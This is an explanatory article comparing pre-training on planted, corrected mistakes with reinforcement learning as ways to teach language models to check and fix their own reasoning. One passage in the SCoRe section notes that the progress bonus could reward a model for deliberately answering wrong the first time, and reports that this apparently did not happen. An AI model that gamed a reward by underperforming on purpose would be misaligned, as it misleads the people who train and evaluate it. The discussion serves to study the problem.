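# Teaching language models to check and correct their own reasoning: pre-training or reinforcement learning

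## Training stages and what self-checking means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. It often rechecks and changes earlier steps. For example, it may write a line of algebra, then "wait, the sign is wrong", then a new line. Developers value this because a long solution has many steps where an error can occur, and one uncorrected error usually makes the result wrong. Researchers disagree about which part of training should teach it. Some favour pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Others favour reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for right answers.

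### From base model to reasoning model

In pre-training, the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published training data, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

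Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but narrows the text to mathematics, code, worked reasoning and similar material. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and its developers included "thinking traces", records of step-by-step reasoning, to prepare the model for later stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now generally have such a stage. The paper's own recipe, for NVIDIA's coding models, includes logs of software agents testing changes and recovering from failures. A model may therefore have seen a good deal of self-correction before any reinforcement learning begins, and many experiments described as starting "from the base model" begin after mid-training.

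The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers to given prompts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pre-training, mid-training and SFT all minimise the same quantity, the negative log-probability of the training text, and differ mainly in the text they use.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it writes itself. When a program can check those answers, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the model's function against unit tests. This kind of reward doesn't measure whether the model checked its work along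 the way.

The order of stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained with SFT, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with RLVR, but the same team also applied RLVR directly to the base model. DeepSeek-R1, an influential open reasoning model, alternated SFT and RL twice (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Most of the computing still goes into the early stages. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, including about 47 for the base model.

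### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one question, the model samples a group of answers (64 in that paper). A scorer gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage":

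$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting any token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal, as Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Where RL Breaks*. GRPO can favour a way of correcting errors only if some of the samples already use it.

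Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so when an answer contains a mistake, a correction and a right result, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Training can distinguish the two only over many samples, as corrections prove to be associated with success and mistakes with failure.

Updating all the weights of a large model takes substantial computing resources, and fine-tuning services generally use a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only an added product $BA$ of two thin matrices. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, full training adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, adjusts 24,576.

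Whether a LoRA add-on is large enough depends on the training stage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full training in RL on mathematics even at rank 1, but falls behind when the dataset is too large for the add-on to absorb, as in pre-training. The company's explanation is that imitation provides information with every token, whereas a reward provides roughly one bit per answer. Its run on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provided about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 add-on had 3 million parameters to store them. An experiment that uses LoRA throughout can therefore weaken continued pre-training without weakening RL.

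### Detecting, correcting, verifying, reflecting

Writers use "self-correction" for several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. If a model has written 17 × 6 = 112, error detection is recognising that this line is wrong, and error correction is replacing 112 with 102. Self-verification is a model judging whether its own finished answer is right or wrong, which does not by itself change the answer. Reflection is only the text a model writes when rechecking its work, such as "let me check that again", and the model may still end by confirming 112.

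*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and correction separately, using three older models and their wrong solutions to 500 school-level word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct a solution it has not recognised as wrong because a prompt to check and correct also gives it a chance to solve the problem again, and the new attempt may be right. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%, and GPT-3.5's higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to label solutions wrong.

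Reflection is the easiest of the four to count, but it is a poor guide to the others. Wang and Chen examined the answers of a one-billion-parameter model late in RL training on school mathematics. Answers containing the phrase "Let's recheck" were right 5.6% of the time. The phrase may not have caused the failures, since a model may be more likely to write it when its reasoning has already gone wrong, but this model seldom recovered after writing it.

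### Errors fixed and errors introduced

A model that revises its work can turn wrong into right and also right into wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, defines a rate for each. The wrong-to-right rate, here $f$, is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. The right-to-wrong rate, $s$, is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. If accuracy was $p$ before revision, it changes by

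$$(1-p)f - p\,s$$

Revision helps only if $f > s \cdot p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are right before revision, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. This condition is arithmetic, so it holds for any model. The multiplier $p/(1-p)$ is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a small tendency to spoil right answers does more harm in a more accurate model. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) stresses the same effect for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

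Many published results give only accuracy before and after self-checking, so readers can't tell how often the model corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich discusses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers and fell from 191 right out of 200 to 183. It could have spoiled 8 right answers and corrected none of its 9 wrong ones, spoiled 17 and corrected all 9, or anything in between.

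The same arithmetic applies to single steps, where small error rates compound. If a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time and a solution needs 50 correct steps, the chance of a fully right solution is $0.98^{50}$, about 36%. Now suppose the model checks each step before going on.

| Wrong steps fixed | Right steps spoiled | Steps right after checking | 50-step solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
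| none | none | 98.00% | 36% |
| 72% | none | 99.44% | 76% |
| 72% | 0.5% | 98.95% | 59% |
| 72% | 1.5% | 97.97% | 36% |

A model that fixes 72% of its errors doubles its success rate. If it also turns one in 200 correct steps into errors, it loses almost half of that gain, and at three in 200 it loses all of it. These small rates have a large effect because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

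The figures are illustrative and assume that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts its analysis of long tasks from the same assumption, but finds that accuracy per step does not stay constant in real models and that these models sometimes correct earlier mistakes.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Studies of RL usually measure something simpler than either rate, namely whether the model solves the problem, and they often allow it several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the number $c$ that are right, and compute

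$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, comes out too low on average.

The choice of $k$ can reverse a conclusion. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt usually fails at $k=1$, but at $k=128$ it succeeds about 92% of the time, since $1-0.98^{128}$ is about 0.92. If RL raises the chance per attempt from 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points, while pass@128 can rise by only about eight. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training has made an answer the model could already produce more likely. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, its pass@$k$ on that problem is zero for every $k$, so a clear rise at high $k$ is better evidence that the model can now solve new problems.

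High $k$ also has a weakness, since it gives lucky guesses more chances to count. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) guards against this by using artificial problems in which a program can check every step. It accepts an answer only if the steps and the result are both right.

Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge who picks out the right answer. With 100 attempts, one of Chen and colleagues' code models produced a working program for 77.5% of problems. When they instead chose the program whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, without running any tests, it worked for 44.5% of problems. Better self-verification could close some of that gap without the model learning to solve any new problems.

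### Three differences inside one question

Moving self-correction training from pre-training to RL usually changes three things besides the timing. The data change from a broad body of text to a narrower set of problems with checkable answers. The objective changes from predicting every token of a given text to earning a reward for the final result. The mistakes also now come from the model itself. A textbook or another model's solution may correct errors that this model would never make, and may not include the errors it typically makes.

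*DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a small model on sampled answers that had passed a correctness check. One used only samples from the initial model, while the other used fresh samples from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh samples later did clearly better. This suggests that learning from its own current output helps a model separately from the use of rewards, although the experiment tested only how well the model solved mathematics problems and did not count errors found or repaired.

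The objectives of pre-training and RL may differ less than they seem to. Song and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 or 1, basic forms of RL amount to training the model on its own successful answers with the same likelihood objective as pre-training. GRPO also lowers the probability of unsuccessful answers. An experiment that varies the data and the source of the mistakes between stages cannot show that one stage did better because of its timing.

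There are three main views on how to teach models to correct themselves. The first is that developers should include "retry data", in which a correction immediately follows each wrong step, in the pre-training text so that the model learns to repair errors while it learns to reason. The second is that a model has to practise on the errors it actually makes, which requires RL. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports this view with a model that, after such training, corrected more of its wrong answers and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The third is that models learn to check and backtrack in pre-training and mid-training, and RL then makes the habits that lead to right answers more frequent.

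## The case for putting corrected mistakes into pre-training data

People who notice a mistake while writing an article usually delete it, so published text contains many correct steps but few wrong steps followed immediately by a correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, suggest that this is why models often fail to fix an error as they make it, even when they can find it afterwards on request. They propose adding retry data, in which wrong steps are followed by corrections, to the pre-training text. Their argument assumes that ordinary text contains few corrected mistakes rather than none, and a study of pre-training checkpoints by the company Essential AI found some self-correction in models trained on such text.

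There are two obvious objections to putting corrected mistakes into pre-training data. Next-token prediction trains a model to reproduce its training text, so a model trained on mistakes might make more of them. Corrected mistakes also seem wasteful if the aim is to teach correct solutions, since the same tokens could hold another correct solution.

Testing this requires text in which every planted error is an error and every correction is right. Ye and colleagues used problems written by an ordinary computer program rather than by GPT-4, because they had seen GPT-4o, a version of that model, defend a wrong solution even after the prompt identified the wrong line.

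### Problems that a program can write and check

The same team had introduced these problems, called iGSM, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024). They imitate GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. A typical iGSM problem describes schools, the studios in each school and the backpacks in each studio. For example, each film studio might have 13 messenger backpacks, and Central High might have as many film studios as two other quantities added together. The sentences giving these facts come in random order, and the model must find a single number, such as the total number of backpacks at Central High. Some of the quantities it needs, such as that total, aren't given in the problem, so the model has to work them out from what each studio contains.

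All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 17 + 13 = 7. This keeps the numbers small and nearly eliminates calculation errors. The remaining difficulty is computing quantities in the right order, and the most common mistake is starting on one before computing everything it depends on.

The number of operations in the solution measures a problem's difficulty. The test problems are longer than any in training. In the medium set, models train on problems with up to 15 operations and are tested on problems with 20 to 23. In the hard set, they train on up to 21 and are tested on 28 to 32. A program checks each solution and counts it as correct only if every step is right.

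Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on only these problems, using the 12-layer design of GPT-2 from 2019. The settings they give for the medium set work out to about 39 billion tokens. "Pre-training" here therefore means a model's whole training, on one kind of problem rather than the usual broad mixture of text.

### How a planted error looks

Each sentence of an iGSM solution names a quantity, assigns it a letter and computes its value. To make retry data, the program inserts an error before each sentence with probability $p$, the retry rate. The error is the name of a quantity that cannot yet be computed, followed by a special token, [BACK]. After each error, the program inserts another with the same probability, so several errors can precede one correct step.

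In one of the paper's examples, the solution begins correctly by finding that each dance studio has 17 school daypacks. Then comes a planted error:

> Define Film Studio's School Daypack as [BACK].

That quantity depends on two others that the solution has not reached. The next sentence is a step that can be taken at this point:

> Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W; so W = 13.

The chance of at least one planted error before a given step is $p$, the chance of at least two is $p^2$, and so on. The average number per step is the sum of these chances:

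$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A retry rate of 0.2 gives one planted error for every four steps, and a rate of 0.5 gives one for every step.

This is a narrow kind of mistake. The solution abandons the wrong step right after naming the quantity, before calculating anything, so no wrong value enters later work. The model learns to abandon a badly chosen step, but not to trace a wrong result to a faulty line several steps earlier.

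### What retry data did for accuracy

Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens. Because planted errors use some of those tokens, the models trained on retry data saw fewer problems than the model trained on error-free text, but they still solved more of the test problems. The table gives the share of 23-operation problems, the longest in the medium set, that each model solved with every step right. The question comes after the description in one version of the set and before it in the other.

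| Retry rate | Planted errors per step | Solved, question last | Solved, question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 0 | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 93.6% | 94.5% |

At the highest rate, accuracy rose from about 78% to 94%, and from about 85% to 94% on the longest problems of the hard set. On problems no longer than those in training, the model trained on error-free data already solved at least 99%.

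The finding that retry data improves accuracy seems fairly secure, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating the solution. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) retrained the error-free model with the published recipe. On 23-operation problems, it produced a right answer with valid steps 39.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% in the original work, and doubling the training raised this only to 41.3%. Two runs of the same recipe differed by more than ten points in how often the final answer was right. Puduppully and colleagues did not train on retry data, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the gain. But because accuracy is so unstable on these long problems, a single difference of 16 points would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger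 than that because retry data at a rate of 0.5 helped in all four versions of the test, and accuracy mostly rose with the retry rate.

All these figures measure how well the models solved problems. Ye and colleagues also counted how often the models produced [BACK], but did not report what share of errors the models corrected.

### Why the model does not learn to make mistakes

In retry data with a rate of 0.5, half of all attempts at a next step are wrong, yet the trained models usually chose a right one because the probability of a mistake is divided among more options. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. The two right choices share half the probability, at 25% each, and the eight wrong ones share the other half, at 6.25% each. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly still gives each right step four times the probability of any wrong one, so a generation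 method that favours the most probable text will select a right step.

At a retry rate of 0.2, where right steps have an even larger advantage over wrong ones, the models used [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even in long problems. At 0.5, the average rose to between two and four. Apart from the abandoned steps, the solutions still contained hardly any unnecessary calculations.

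Masking is a common precaution against learning errors. It leaves the wrong tokens in the text but removes them from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model reads errors without being trained to write them. In this experiment masking made little difference. Averaged over all the tests, models trained at a rate of 0.5 scored 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. Masking did reduce the number of retries at the highest rate.

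The probabilities explain why retry data does little harm, but not why it helps. Error-free text contains no examples of steps that follow a mistake, so a model trained on it has no training for continuing after a mistake during a test. The format also gives it no way to withdraw the wrong step. Retry data provides millions of examples of a signal to go back followed by a correct step.

The experiment does not rule out a second explanation. Every planted error also labels one quantity as not yet computable, and practice with those labels might help a model choose correctly the first time rather than recover from mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy rose by 10 to 14 points, and just under 0.3 retries per problem would be enough to produce that gain. Correction could therefore be the main cause, but the retry counts do not establish that it is.

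### Detection came cheaply, correction did not

The strongest part of the argument for pre-training is the contrast between detecting errors and correcting them. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on error-free solutions and tested whether its activations already encoded that a step was wrong. They froze the model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, along with a very small adjustment to the table that turns tokens into vectors. Just after the model named a quantity, the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be computed yet. A second version of the probe, with somewhat more trainable parameters, did equally well after training on 0.25% as many tokens as the model had needed.

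A model that contains this information can still name the wrong quantity. The paper suggests this happens because the model has to compare all the candidates at once before naming one. After naming a quantity, it can concentrate its computation on that one, which makes it easier to determine whether the quantity is ready to be computed.

However, the 99% figure covers all quantities, most of which are easy to classify. The hard cases are the ones the model gets wrong. Part 2.1 reports that the probe correctly classified the first wrong quantity in each failed solution as "not ready" only about 60% of the time, or between 57% and 77% depending on the problem set. A detector can be almost perfect over all steps and still miss a third or more of the real errors, because real errors are rare and resemble correct steps.

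Ye and colleagues next tried using error detection to correct mistakes without retry data. Whenever the probe detected an error, their system deleted the sentence and the model regenerated it, up to ten times per solution. On 23-operation problems with the question last, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%, while pre-training on retry data raised it to 94% or 95%. Beam search, which follows several partial solutions at once and keeps the most probable, brought no noticeable improvement even when it followed 32 at a time.

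The authors conclude that correction is a different skill from trying again at random, but some of their evidence shows that detecting the model's own mistakes was also a bottleneck. Regenerating helped much more when they replaced the probe with a perfect detector, so the shortfall with the real probe came largely from missed errors. Detecting errors may be "almost free" in general, but it isn't for the particular errors that a model makes.

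The same distinction is sharper in an experiment with larger models. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles with planted and corrected errors. On Sudoku, one model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a copy trained without planted errors. On multiplication, the same model flagged 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. When it failed to correct one, it often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

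### Adding correction after pre-training

Ye and colleagues tested whether models could learn to correct mistakes after pre-training. They took models pre-trained on error-free solutions and trained them further on retry data, updating only a LoRA add-on in one set of runs and all the weights in another. The table shows accuracy on 23-operation problems with the question first, at a retry rate of 0.2.

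| Training | Errors in the loss | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pre-training only | 78.3% | not applicable |
| then LoRA, rank 4 | 59.4% | 73.0% |
| then LoRA, rank 32 | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| then LoRA, rank 256 | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| then full fine-tuning | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Retry data from the start | 88.3% | 90.9% |

No LoRA run in this table improved on the original model, and the smallest add-on lowered accuracy by 19 points. Masking made a large difference for small (low-rank) add-ons, although it hardly mattered in pre-training. A small add-on apparently learned the planted errors but not enough of the recovery to compensate. At other settings, a very large add-on with masking occasionally beat the original model, but LoRA generally did not improve on it.

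The authors' explanation is that after a mistake, a model must revise its internal computation to find another way forward, and that learning to do this takes larger changes to the weights than a small add-on can make. They "strongly discourage" using fine-tuning to teach error correction and recommend putting mistakes and corrections into pre-training data.

Full fine-tuning complicates that recommendation because it worked as well as including retry data from the start of pre-training. The paper sets this result aside because the fine-tuning used as many tokens as the original pre-training, so it treats the method as continued pre-training.

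### Mistakes that cost almost nothing to make

Retry data is easy to produce for iGSM because a program has a list of which quantities depend on which. Real mathematics text has no such list, so Ye and colleagues tried a method that requires no understanding of the problem. Before a step in a correct solution, they inserted the name of a quantity from a later step, followed by [BACK]. The insertion is often a real error, because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones, but sometimes it is not, because the later step could equally well have come at that point.

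At low rates, the fake errors did little harm. With the question last, the model trained with fake errors at a rate of 0.1 scored 90.1% on 23-operation problems, against 90.6% with true errors at the same rate. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.1%, well below the 77.7% scored by the model trained without errors. One likely reason is that training on fake errors that were actually valid steps teaches the model to reject correct work. This raises the right-to-wrong rate discussed in the previous section, and the effect grows with the number of fake errors.

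Inserting any quantity that the problem mentioned and that had not yet been computed worked less well than inserting one from a later step. The best average over all tests was 93.5%, compared with 95.5% for quantities from later steps and 91.8% for error-free training. The authors think quantities from later steps help because they train the model not to skip ahead. They suggest that developers could have another model rewrite real mathematics text to include mistakes of this sort, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

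### Reflection in a model of proteins

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to biology in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*. A mass spectrometer breaks up a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) and records the masses of the pieces. Their model uses these measurements to write out the peptide one amino acid at a time. The usual vocabulary for this task consists of amino acids, with no way to mark the last one as wrong, so the researchers added a "reflect" token.

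They planted errors in two ways. One put a random amino acid in a random position, and the other used an amino acid from later in the same peptide, much like the fake mistakes in iGSM. They followed each error with the reflect token and the right amino acid. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they always excluded the planted error from the loss. They planted fresh errors in every batch so that the model would not see the same altered sequence repeatedly.

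Averaged over nine species, the standard model got 52% of peptides entirely right. The best reflection-trained model, with errors in 90% of its training sequences, got 60%. A standard model fine-tuned on sequences with planted errors got about 51% and never produced the reflect token in testing. The researchers conclude that models have to learn reflection in pre-training.

This fits the claim of Ye and colleagues, but their figures also show few corrections. The best model used the reflect token in 4.5% of sequences. Only 12.7% of those reflections corrected an error, and 67.8% kept the original amino acid. Assuming about one reflection in each sequence that used the token, the model corrected an error in roughly 0.6% of all sequences, while the share of fully correct peptides rose by about eight percentage points. Even if every correction had made a whole peptide correct, corrections would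 explain less than a tenth of the gain.

Most of the benefit must have come from something else, and Zhang and colleagues identify reduced overfitting as a good candidate. Without planted errors, their model began to do better on its training examples and worse on new ones. The constantly changing errors largely prevented this. That would be useful, but it is not self-correction. Higher accuracy after training on corrected mistakes, including in the iGSM results, therefore does not by itself show that the model corrects mistakes.

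In a small further test, the researchers took ten sequences in which the model had missed an error and inserted the reflect token by hand at the right place. The model then produced the correct sequence in two of the ten. For this model, flagging the error was usually not enough to get it corrected.

The comparison with fine-tuning is not fully secure, because the paper does not report how much fine-tuning the model received and the two models were trained on different errors. The fine-tuned model was trained on only random errors, in 60% of sequences, whereas the best pre-trained model was trained on both kinds, in 90%. With the same random errors at the same rate, pre-training reached about 56%, about five points higher than fine-tuning.

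### The stage of training, or the amount?

The iGSM experiment supports a claim about LoRA better than it supports one about pre-training. On the medium problems, LoRA, full fine-tuning and the original pre-training all used the same number of tokens, but the failures and the success differed in how much of the model could change. Within the model's layers, even the largest LoRA add-on changed only the query and value matrices, two of the components that control how tokens use information from one another, though Ye and colleagues call it almost equivalent to full fine-tuning. It also adjusted the token embedding table. By a rough count, it trained about 9 million parameters within the layers, compared with about 85 million in those layers as a whole. The feed-forward parts, which hold most of the layers' weights, stayed frozen.

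Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, and about 39 billion tokens of retry data would be a lot for any small set of added weights to learn. The failure may be due more to this limit than to anything peculiar to error correction.

In the paper's closest test of timing, introducing retry data later made little difference. A model that learned from error-free solutions first and retry data second did about as well as one that had retry data from the start, and better on some tests, but it had also received twice as many tokens. When both models received the larger number of tokens, starting late had no significant advantage. The results also showed no lasting handicap from first learning to reason without mistakes.

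The practical argument still holds in a weaker form. If teaching correction later takes as much training as the whole of pre-training, a developer would do better to include the retry data from the beginning. But the paper reports full fine-tuning with only one amount of data, so it does not establish how much was necessary. A tenth as much might have been enough, or might have failed completely. The amount matters a great deal for large models, because a mid-training stage of many billions of tokens is practical for their developers but a second pre-training is not.

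Wu and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 worked solutions, a fifth of them with planted errors, while the iGSM models saw more than 50 million blocks of text, often with several problems in each. Training on the smaller dataset raised accuracy by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten points on Sudoku for two of the three models. The tasks and models also differed, so quantity alone cannot be assumed to explain the contrast with the iGSM results. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the difference between planted and natural errors. But the errors in the iGSM retry data were also planted, drawn at random from quantities that could not yet be calculated, and models trained on them improved on problems where the only mistakes were their own. Planted errors can evidently work when there are enough of them and the possible mistakes are all of one simple type.

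That simplicity also limits how far the result generalises. In iGSM, every error has the same form, becomes recognisable within a few words, and has a correction that is certain to be right. In an ordinary proof, a false assumption may not cause a visible problem until a page later. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their data would directly improve a commercial model, and they present the work as a search for principles.

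The experiment also compared only two ways of imitating text and left out the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL). Applying RL directly to the model trained on error-free data would not have been an informative test of learned correction in this format, because [BACK] never appeared in that model's training data and its samples would hardly ever contain a recovery to reward. A fairer test would first train the model on a small amount of retry data and then train it with RL.

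Research on other puzzles suggests that training on examples of backtracking before RL can work. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), RL alone made no progress on hard Sudoku, with the reward stuck at about 0.1, while models first trained on solutions with backtracking did learn. The best amount of backtracking varied with the task. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, examples with a single backtrack prepared models better than examples with none or many. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) started from a model trained on Countdown searches that included dead ends. After RL with GRPO, the model no longer made the same number of mistakes as the searches it had imitated, which its developers interpret as the discovery of new strategies. Both experiments measured success on puzzles, not the share of errors repaired.

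## The case for teaching self-correction by reinforcement learning

A model that learns from errors planted in its training data doesn't encounter the mistakes it makes itself until someone uses it. Supporters of RL argue that it should practise correcting its own mistakes during training. Their case grew out of a 2023 finding that language models often made their reasoning worse when they reviewed it.

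### When review lowered accuracy

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again, without any hint about whether the original answer was right. After two rounds of review, all four models did worse on both school mathematics and commonsense questions. On mathematics, GPT-4 had 183 of 200 answers right after the first round, as mentioned earlier, and 178 after the second. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over both rounds. On the commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

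Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that some of those studies compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so a right answer could never become wrong. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, a correction of 57% of its wrong answers. But each question has five options, and guessing at random among the untried ones would correct 50% of the wrong answers in two rounds.

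The authors conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. They also argue that self-review should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation. In their test, three copies of a model produced nine responses while debating their answers and reached 83.0% accuracy on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

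The 2023 result no longer holds for language models in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that newer models mostly gain from reviewing their answers. On SAT questions, review removed about two thirds of their errors on average and changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of questions. On harder tests, that share reached 13.25%. The newer models differ from the older ones in every stage of training, so comparing them does not show which stage produced the improvement.

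### Why imitating corrections was not enough

An obvious remedy is SFT on examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, from Google DeepMind, tested this before turning to RL. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted 500 competition mathematics problems. It was then told that there might be an error and asked to correct any it found.

The researchers tried two kinds of SFT on the model's own output. STaR used cases in which the model had changed a wrong answer to a right one. Pair-SFT paired a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem. They also tested a version of each method with added examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the team's RL method. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

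| Method | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine (prompting only) | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
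| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

STaR's original examples all contained a wrong answer that needed changing, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before training. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged fixed that problem but halved the number of corrections. With Pair-SFT, the same addition eliminated corrections. The researchers call this behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer at once and then change little or nothing.

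Pair-SFT also failed in a second way. During training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of wrong solutions from its original version, but worse at correcting the solutions it was now producing. The training data contained the original version's mistakes, which no longer matched the model's own as it changed.

### How SCoRe rewards improvement

RL avoids training on outdated mistakes because the model keeps producing new attempts, but it does not automatically prevent collapse. When the researchers used ordinary RL to reward the answer given after review, accuracy rose both before and after review, but the gap did not grow. A model can earn the full reward by solving the problem on the first attempt and then repeating the answer, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

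SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In Stage I, the reward depends only on the revised answer, while a strong penalty keeps the initial answers close to those of the original model. The model cannot raise its reward by getting the answer right at once, so it has to learn to make better revisions. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the revised answer earns

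$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, preferably above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 and keeping a right one earns 1. Staying wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

This reward could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, including the initial answer's own reward, while two right answers earn only 2. That does not seem to have happened on mathematics, where accuracy before review rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

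### What SCoRe improved

In the paper's main result for mathematics, review lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%. SCoRe mostly trained the model to leave right answers alone, and the Self-Refine prompt had achieved much of that without training.

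SCoRe's advantage over Pair-SFT is also smaller than it looks from the main figure. Out of 500 problems, SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, while Pair-SFT corrected 27 and made 18 wrong. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to correct.

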